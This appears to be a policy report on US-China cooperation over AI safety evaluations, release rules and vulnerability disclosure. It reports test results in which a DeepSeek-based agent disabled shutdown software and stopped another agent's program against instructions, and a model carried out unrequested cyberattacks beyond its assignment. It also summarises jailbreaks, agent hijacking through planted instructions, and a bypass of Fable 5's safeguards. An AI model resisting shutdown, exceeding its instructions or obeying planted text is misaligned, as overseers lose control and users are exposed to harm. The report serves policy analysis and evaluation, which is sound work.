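| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
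| NIST, via The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the estimates fall between four and eight months, so a lead of about half a year is a fair summary for 2026. A two-month difference between two rows is not good evidence that China's position has changed. Release dates also add noise, because a developer that holds back a finished model for safety tests will look further behind, or less far ahead, than it is.

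Single comparisons can suggest very different gaps between countries' models. Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos model, which suggests the two are nearly equal. Irregular recorded three successes in 13 scenarios for GLM-5.3, and nine in 10 for GPT-6 Astra in a separate test, which suggests a wide gap. Both findings can be accurate, because the tasks and the American models were different and Irregular's two tests were not identical.

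Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

### American tests of Chinese weaknesses

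CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Two of the evaluation's findings concerned vulnerabilities.

In a jailbreak, a user words a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. CAISI reported that with a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the results don't describe DeepSeek's own online service.

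In agent hijacking, a third party plants instructions in material that a model is handling for an honest user, such as an email it is sorting. CAISI had tried out such tests on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated workplaces with tools for tasks such as banking and travel. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

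By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, choosing the most effective for each situation, but never hijacked it. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks did better, though it needed more tries than against other open-weight models and fewer than against closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI applied the best of 30 known jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten practical attack-development tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. UK AISI and CAISI likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

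When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra classifiers, but tested the Chinese models as bare weights. It explains that this is how someone who downloads a Chinese model would run it. That is the right test for a government worried about open-weight models, since a malicious user would not install a classifier. However, it does not fairly measure whether Chinese developers can build safeguards, because CAISI never tested Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services. Users who download a model can also strip out its refusals, so CAISI's figures measure only how easy misuse is through prompts.

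Politics has also affected how the American government presents these results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese official would be unlikely to see a report introduced that way as neutral. The findings look less partisan than Lutnick's introduction. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for the same work. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. It also published GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking.

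### Chinese tests of Chinese and American models

Chinese institutes have published less, and most of their public work covers Chinese models. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute with government ties, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and rated two as high risk. Zhang and colleagues report that one of its measures was how often a non-expert could get complete attack code out of a model, which CAISI would call an uplift test.

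In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the framework it had written with Concordia AI to evaluate Chinese and American models against the same thresholds. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had passed the lower yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework prescribes biology benchmarks that include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, according to Zhang and colleagues. Both came from American research groups, so Chinese and American testers already have some biology questions in common.

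The most detailed recent Chinese test is by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 to see whether the agent would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. When warned that a shutdown was coming, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In a long task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interfering.

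One added instruction changed the result almost twentyfold. An American summary could quote only the 39% and a Chinese one only the 2%, but both figures are needed to show that the model mostly obeys an explicit order and can't be relied on to infer it.

Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service, while CAISI downloads model weights, so their set-ups would differ even if they chose the same questions. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from the company. It also cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, a caveat that CAISI's GLM-5.2 report lacks. On these points, the Chinese group's work deserves about as much trust as the American agency's. Such work from China is rarer, though, and The Straits Times calls it unusual.

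Chinese developers seldom publish safety results themselves. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had published results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. An American official looking for Chinese results to compare would therefore find very few. The count doesn't show that Chinese companies test less than American ones, because they may have tested more in private. SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American developers, which publish safety reports for some major models.

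### What allies learned from testing together

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China was not among them, and none of the American or Chinese statements about the 2026 dialogue suggests that it has joined since.

The network began with a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model. The testers examined its general knowledge, whether it made up details that were not in a text it was given, and how well it worked in several languages. In the next exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, they sent harmful requests to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. In a further exercise in 2025, they tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

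Grading caused much of the trouble in the multilingual exercise. Testers used another AI model to judge whether answers were harmful, but its reliability compared with human reviewers varied between languages. Literal translation could also make a realistic request odd, so testers needed to adapt the prompts to local circumstances. The human reviewers needed clearer instructions too. These problems arose even though the institutes were on good terms and had chosen the same models. Rival states running a joint test in English and Chinese would face the same problems with less goodwill between them.

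Britain and the United States jointly evaluated Kimi K3 within a week of its launch on 16 July. They did this by keeping to a narrow subject and labelling the result preliminary. The model's overall cyber rating rested on a single benchmark, so they gave it a wider margin of error.

### What a shared test report would have to state

The World Internet Conference asks countries to coordinate evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". A report that met this standard could be short. Leaving aside whether either side would hand over the test questions themselves, it would need to give:

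1. the exact model and version, who ran it, and which safeguards were on
2. the harness, the prompts, and the limits on tokens, steps and time
3. the kind of task, the language, and whether the model could have seen the answers in training
4. the rule for success, including how testers counted refusals, technical failures and cheating
5. the number of attempts and successes, with a confidence interval
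6. what testers did to draw out the model's full ability, and any sign that it held back or recognised the test
7. the score of at least one well-known model under the same conditions.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes most of this, but not the second half of item 6. The last item is the most useful check between rivals. If an American and a Chinese institute get different scores for a new model and differ by the same amount on an old one, a difference in set-up is the likely cause.

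An open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 would be the obvious model to test first. Both institutes could download the same file and run it on their own computers, so neither government would have to give the other access to a model it did not already have.

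## What can be shared without helping a rival

Even if American and Chinese testers started with a model that both can download, they would still have to decide how much to tell each other about the tests. Sharing a rule for counting refusals would reveal almost nothing, but sharing questions about making a pathogen, or the prompts that get the best answers from a model, could help the other side's weapons scientists or AI companies.

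*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of working with a rival on different kinds of safety research. All 22 researchers work at Western universities and research organisations, and their ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements.

### How cooperation on safety can backfire

Safety research sometimes makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, in which developers train a model to give the answers people prefer, makes models better behaved and more useful. A government might not want to pay for an advance like this if everyone else gets it too. It would be more worried about research that helped its rival catch up.

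Cooperation can also reveal secrets about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-driven hacking could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know how those networks work, which no government wants to explain to a rival. Joint work can also give the other side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of work against these risks.

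| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

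Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an incident or a list of what a company's safety framework should contain. They are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. They can still favour one side, since states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Beijing may suspect that Bessent's "best practices" would serve American interests.

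Verification researchers look for ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A method for checking that figure doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model. The main dangers are that inspectors see more than they should in a data centre, or that one side builds a flaw into the tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

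Evaluations are riskier to share, partly because they can reveal ways to elicit better performance from a model. Researchers found some years ago that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A precise measure of a dangerous skill can also guide someone trying to build a model with that skill, and good tests of biological or cyber skills contain specialist knowledge.

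The paper recommends keeping to less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would be safer, but Washington and Beijing are mainly worried about hackers, weapons and loss of control. They could also quarrel over bias, because CAISI counts agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points as a fault in a model, while Chinese regulators require models to uphold "core socialist values".

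Bucknall and colleagues rate no risk in any area as high, and they do not conclude that rivals should avoid working together on evaluations. They leave the benefits for others to study, though whether a risk is worth taking depends on them. A moderate risk might be worth taking to prevent a pandemic but not to make a chatbot more polite.

### What the two governments could exchange

The exchange Bessent expects could include both protocols and evaluations, so its risk depends on what officials hand over. In this table, entries in plain text apply the judgements of Bucknall and colleagues to single items, and entries in italics are judgements made for this report.

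| Item | Could it advance AI or help the rival? | Could it reveal secrets? | Could it give an opening for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk vocabulary | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Test procedures and report formats | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Minimal | Minimal if they leave out security details; *moderate if they rest on classified tests* | Minimal |
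| Summary results | *Minimal* | *Minimal for open-weight models, moderate for unreleased ones* | *Minimal* |
| Test questions | Minimal to moderate | Moderate for weapons and cyberattacks, low for bias | Limited; *a developer could train on them and spoil the test* |
| Elicitation methods | Particularly sensitive, since they may directly improve a model | *Moderate for weapons and cyberattacks* | *Moderate, since they also help people misuse a model* |
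| Specific weaknesses | *Minimal* | *Moderate, since details may show how testers work* | *High until users are protected* |
| Access to an unreleased model | *High, since a rival could study or copy it* | *High* | Greater than for test questions, though tampering would probably not go unnoticed |

The first three items are suitable for an early meeting. American and Chinese officials could agree on what counts as a serious cyber capability without either side describing its tests. Thresholds would be harder for Washington to share than for American companies, because the companies publish their safety frameworks while the NSA's benchmarks are classified. The two governments could still agree on a threshold in words, such as whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a defended network without help.

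Summary results mean little without some account of elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities, but those methods are among the most sensitive items to share. A report could describe the testers' effort in general terms, saying that they allowed ten attempts, gave the model a search tool and spent two weeks improving their prompts, but leave out the prompts themselves. A reader in Beijing could then judge how much a model's failure on a test proved without learning how to make a Chinese model stronger.

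Secure computing environments that keep test data private could protect test questions, and Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of them. If these became reliable, an American institute could run secret questions on a Chinese model without showing them to its developer. But both sides would need to trust the equipment, and Chinese officials were unwilling even to let Nvidia's chips pass through American hands for testing.

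American and Chinese researchers already share much of this knowledge without going through officials. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most American work in the field has no foreign authors. Before refusing to share a method, a government should therefore check whether its researchers have already published it.

### A weakness in a rival's open-weight model

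Suppose CAISI discovered a new weakness in a Chinese open-weight model used by many American companies, and the weakness let outsiders take control of agents built on the model. If CAISI told the developer, the developer could make the next version safer for users in both countries. If it told only American intelligence agencies, they could use the weakness against Chinese organisations that ran the same model. But American users would stay exposed, and a criminal group might find the weakness too.

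Deciding whether to disclose a flaw is harder for open-weight models than for ordinary software, because releasing a better version does not repair the copies already in use. A public warning would show attackers where to look while many users were still running the old version. However, anyone who runs a copy can limit what its agents can do without waiting for the developer. CAISI could therefore protect many Americans by warning them directly.

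The US government makes such decisions about ordinary software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a review board, whose members come from the intelligence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. The board weighs the danger to users against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement and military operations. The charter favours telling the maker unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The NSA, which collects foreign intelligence, provides the board's secretariat.

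It is unclear whether this process covers weaknesses in AI models. Officials wrote the charter for flaws in hardware and software, five years before ChatGPT appeared. A bug in the program that runs a model would clearly qualify. But a model's susceptibility to agent hijacking comes from its training, and the board might not treat it as a flaw, in which case CAISI would have no settled rule to follow.

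Under China's rule, the state learns of flaws earlier. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products have had two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. People who find an unpublished flaw may not give the details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. If the rule applies to AI models, a Chinese laboratory that found a weakness in an OpenAI model could tell OpenAI but not CAISI.

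The rule also affects what CAISI can safely tell a Chinese developer. If CAISI warned Z.ai, the ministry could know within two days, probably before most American users had protected themselves. Researchers at the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that the ministry shares such reports with bodies linked to China's civilian intelligence service, so a warning to Z.ai may reach that service too.

Beijing takes early reporting of software flaws seriously. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that much of the world's software uses to keep records. The engineer followed normal practice among security researchers and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

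Neither system provides for telling a rival government about a weakness. When a weakness mainly endangers honest users, it is probably best to warn domestic operators first, tell the developer shortly afterwards, and agree on a publication date. Chinese intelligence might learn of the weakness early, but Chinese companies run the same model, so Beijing would have its own reason to want it repaired.

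The case for keeping quiet about a weakness is stronger if few Americans use the model and Chinese security agencies rely on it. If the weakness looks deliberate, CAISI should warn users and tell the developer last, since warning the developer might only alert the people who put it there.

### What Britain and the United States share

Allies exchange the items at the bottom of the table as well as those at the top. On 1 April 2024, the American and British governments signed an agreement for their AI safety institutes to develop common testing methods, exchange staff and information, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

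The institutes soon moved from testing public models to testing unreleased ones. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after their release. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. Each institute ran its own tests alongside the other's, so they could compare findings without merging their methods.

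Government testers later got deeper access. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described giving them versions of models with some safeguards removed, along with unpublished information about how the safeguards worked. OpenAI also said that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for users, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Disclosure can work this way when a developer trusts the tester to report weaknesses rather than exploit them.

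The partnership survived the change of president in Washington and new names for both institutes. The institutes' joint report on Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows they were still working together, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the report is little evidence of how much access British testers now get to unreleased American ones. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026, which barred every "foreign person" from two of Anthropic's models, would as written have shut out British testers as well as Chinese ones.

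Several conditions that made the joint tests possible are missing between Washington and Beijing. The developers consented, and the two governments involved have shared some of their most secret intelligence since the 1940s. Bucknall and colleagues class the joint tests as collaboration, in which parties work together, as distinct from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. Rivals could achieve a good deal through coordination alone, for example by each testing the same open-weight model and exchanging reports.

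### Nuclear safety between rivals

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and other cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues draw two explanations for the sharing from his work: both governments could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

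China later asked the United States for help with the same technology. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, brought the request home from a visit to China's test site in the early 1980s. American officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That treaty had not existed when the United States helped the Soviet Union. By 1994, Los Alamos thought that China might have received such help from Russia, in which case the refusal had only delayed China and lost the United States some influence.

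According to Siegfried Hecker, American and Chinese laboratories cooperated most successfully on safeguards, the methods for measuring, tracking and guarding nuclear material. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and promoted exchanges with Chinese laboratories, so he is well informed but not neutral. American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in 1984. The five who had completed long visits by July 1994 later formed the foundation of China's safeguards system.

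A formal programme between the two countries' nuclear laboratories began the same month. Its high point was a week in June 1998, when American and Chinese specialists showed officials in Beijing how several technologies could work together to protect nuclear material. In 1994 Hecker had found safety and security practices at the host institute lax or missing, but he says they have since improved dramatically.

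The State Department limited the programme to safeguards and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Chinese scientists wanted to discuss making warheads safer, and Hecker recommended including this, but the programme did not cover it. The Energy Department also turned down a Chinese request to visit the American test site in Nevada, although an American group had toured the Chinese site in 1990.

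The subject Washington excluded may have been the one where help mattered most. Los Alamos suspected that Chinese warheads lacked "one-point safety". A warhead has this property if an accidental explosion at a single point in its conventional explosive cannot set off a significant nuclear blast. Advice on this could have prevented a terrible accident, but it would have been close to advice on warhead design. The same problem arises in AI with elicitation and the most dangerous capabilities, where useful safety advice overlaps with useful technical help.

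The word "safety" was also an unreliable guide to what China was doing. In October 1994, Hecker's hosts at China's main weapons centre told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. China carried out a test that week without telling him. According to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard University, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads.

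The United States learned a lot from the exchanges too. Hecker writes that his 1994 visit gave Americans far more insight into China's weapons establishment than they had ever had. Three of the five Americans who toured the test site in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis. A government that worries about what its rival will learn from an exchange should also consider what its own experts will learn.

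### Why the exchanges ended

The programme ended in 1999 because of an espionage scandal. A committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, widened an inquiry into transfers of missile and space technology to include the weapons laboratories. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The *New York Times* reported that the suspected leak had come from Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, with mishandling restricted information but never with spying. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short.

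In April 1999, a US government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained American secrets by espionage, and judged that the information had probably sped up parts of China's weapons work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before cutting them off. Hecker says that Washington ignored this advice, and that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He reports no finding by the panel that the stolen information came from the exchange programme.

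American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and Beijing broke off relations with the laboratories. When Hecker tried to restart the work in 2004, a Chinese general demanded a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The Bush administration was willing to call the cooperation legal but not beneficial, because that would have contradicted the Cox report. The general insisted on both, since the report had also humiliated China's weapons scientists by suggesting to the Chinese public that they were thieves.

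Some cooperation resumed with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. But the direct link between the weapons laboratories never recovered, so Hecker does not know how far China's weapons complex adopted the better practices.

Even civilian work has since stalled. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American nonprofit. In July 2026, NTI helped bring private experts from both countries together at the centre to continue the discussion.

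An AI exchange could end the same way. Washington already accuses Chinese entities of stealing American technology, and if a large theft from an American laboratory came to light, Congress would probably demand an end to the talks whether or not they had played any part in it. Officials could prepare by recording exactly what they share and what each country gains. Los Alamos produced a similar document in 2004, listing the benefits, risks and precautions for each proposed area of work, but the programme had stopped five years earlier.

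### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments owned the nuclear laboratories and decided what was secret, but private companies develop most frontier AI models. CAISI has no power to make OpenAI or Anthropic reveal their methods, so an American promise to share testing practice covers only what the government's own testers know, unless the companies agree to help.

A coded lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and test procedures and report formats resemble the lock in this way. But a better way of eliciting a model's abilities can make the model more useful, so elicitation methods are closer to the advice on warheads that Washington refused to give.

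In one respect, the case for sharing is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because American companies run Chinese open-weight models. A fault in one of those models can harm Americans directly, so the US government has a more immediate interest in helping Chinese developers find it.

The gap between the two countries is also much smaller in AI than it was in nuclear testing. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests by 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and the American laboratories expected to teach more than they learned. The American lead in AI is around half a year, so China has less to gain from an exchange, but each month of the lead is more valuable to Washington.

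The greatest practical difference between the nuclear programme and an AI exchange is time. The nuclear programme held its first workshops two years after the State Department approved it and began joint projects a year later. If an AI exchange also took three years to begin joint projects, it would start with models several generations newer than the ones officials had in mind when they agreed to it.

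## What governments could agree about releasing models

An agreement about release would affect when companies may sell their main product, or whether they may give it away, whereas officials can compare test procedures without changing what any company does. In the United States, companies make most of these decisions, so the government would be making promises on behalf of OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments could also replace a poor test method a year later, but they could not recall weights that a developer had published.

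Releasing models has diplomatic value too, especially for China. In July 2026, Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Beijing pitched the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September against using safety as grounds for the "denial of technology". If Beijing promised Washington that Chinese developers would hold back some of their free models, it would disappoint the countries it is courting.

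### The June suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model unless Anthropic obtained a licence, and gave no details of the security concern.

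Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence. The letter cited two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the regulation could justify denying access to an ordinary customer in Canada.

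Both powers concern exports, so the order's legality depends on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that the answers are enough, because a rival can train its own model on many of them. The Harvard essay disputes this because the regulations do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

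An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce exempted some users of Mythos 5 three days later and withdrew the licence requirement entirely on 30 June, so the courts may never settle the question. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, but under the letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a licence is "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

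The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the US government took an American model off the market for something a Chinese model could still do.

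Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that such letters did not need formal approval from other departments. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary process.

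Those tools are a poor basis for an international promise because they apply only to foreigners. The order shut Americans out of Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. Once developers can check nationality, a similar letter could leave a dangerous model on sale in the United States and deny it to everyone else, which other governments would hardly regard as restraint.

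### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI decided how to restrict GPT-6 Astra based on what users could do with it. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules, ranks dangerous capabilities, with Critical as the highest level. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

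On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it as OpenAI's first model to reach that level, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began giving access to a limited set of organisations. Within days, paying ChatGPT users and business customers were to get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also planned to loosen the cyber safeguards for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

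In September, OpenAI had released Astra in one sense but was withholding it in another. If the United States and China had agreed that nobody should release a model at the Critical level, they could have argued for months about whether OpenAI had broken the agreement. A workable agreement would have to specify the capability and who may use it.

Staged release also requires reliable safeguards. Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on the software supply chain, against targets outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These runs do not show how the public version of Astra behaves, but they do show how much depends on its safeguards.

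No federal licence required any of these stages. OpenAI set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and designed the restrictions. An American official could describe this to Beijing as good practice, but could not promise that the next developer would do the same.

### The dispute over open weights

Chinese developers released some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, but SemiAnalysis found that they seldom publish safety results by launch day. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, about eight months after releasing the weights. Much of the public evidence about the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 comes from American and British government testers, who examined the models after launch.

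Supporters of open weights can point to the June suspension. A hospital in Europe that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, while one running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that he worried less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it. Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, whereas Chinese testers cannot do this with Fable 5.

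The suspension also illustrates the case against open release. Within about two weeks of the order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The update took effect for every user at once, but Z.ai could not update copies of GLM-5.2 that users have already downloaded, and anyone who wants to misuse a copy can remove its safeguards anyway.

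Both sides have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell closed models, and Roytburg notes that the testing and verification they propose would be easiest for a few rich companies to afford. Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models.

Much of the disagreement is about how much an open model adds to the tools people already have. Publishing Kimi K2.7 changes little if a dozen other models can find the same flaws. The lag of around half a year behind American models also helps against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before an equally capable open model appears. That argument fails for biological weapons, because people can't be made resistant to them in six months, so the case for limiting open weights is strongest there.

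### Copying models through their outputs

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, which means training their own models on those models' answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, data about the requests and information from other companies.

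These figures are specific, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying records. They also do not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. A company might send a rival's model thousands of questions to compare the two companies' models, though it would not need thousands of false accounts for that.

Chinese officials rejected the accusation when the White House made it in the spring, and said that Washington was suppressing Chinese companies. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in more technical detail. In its *Nature* paper, the company said that R1's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and electronic books, and that it did not deliberately include answers from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained such answers, so the model may have learned from them indirectly. This is a plausible explanation for R1,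 but it was published before Anthropic's accusation and does not address the false accounts.

Distillation complicates any agreement about release, because anyone who can query a closed model can use its answers to train another. American officials could cite this as a reason to bar all Chinese users, and Chinese officials could reply that such a ban is another reason to publish weights. A narrower rule against false accounts would be easier to defend, and it could also benefit Chinese companies that sell access to their own models.

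### Five possible agreements

The possible subjects range from explaining each country's rules to jointly limiting what anyone may release. The table shows what each government could deliver under the law as of early December 2026.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how decisions are made | Could describe its voluntary process and its export powers, except for classified parts | Could describe how its internet regulator, the CAC, registers and assesses services |
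| Agreeing which tests come first | Could ask companies to run them | Could add them to the CAC's assessment of public services |
| Giving notice of a major release | Could pass on what a developer agrees to share | Could report public services that the CAC is assessing |
| Common thresholds for withholding weights | Could urge restraint, but has no clear power to stop publication | Has no published rule specific to weights, but could put pressure on developers |
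| Mutual restraint | Would need a new statute | Could refuse public launches, but would need new rules for models used in-house |

An explanation of Commerce's letter would have been useful in June. An official in Beijing could have read the letter as a response to a faulty safeguard or as a move against China, since it cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. Even members of Congress were asking about the reasons a month later. American officials have questions too, such as whether a Chinese developer needs anyone's approval before it publishes weights. Both governments could answer such questions without committing to anything.

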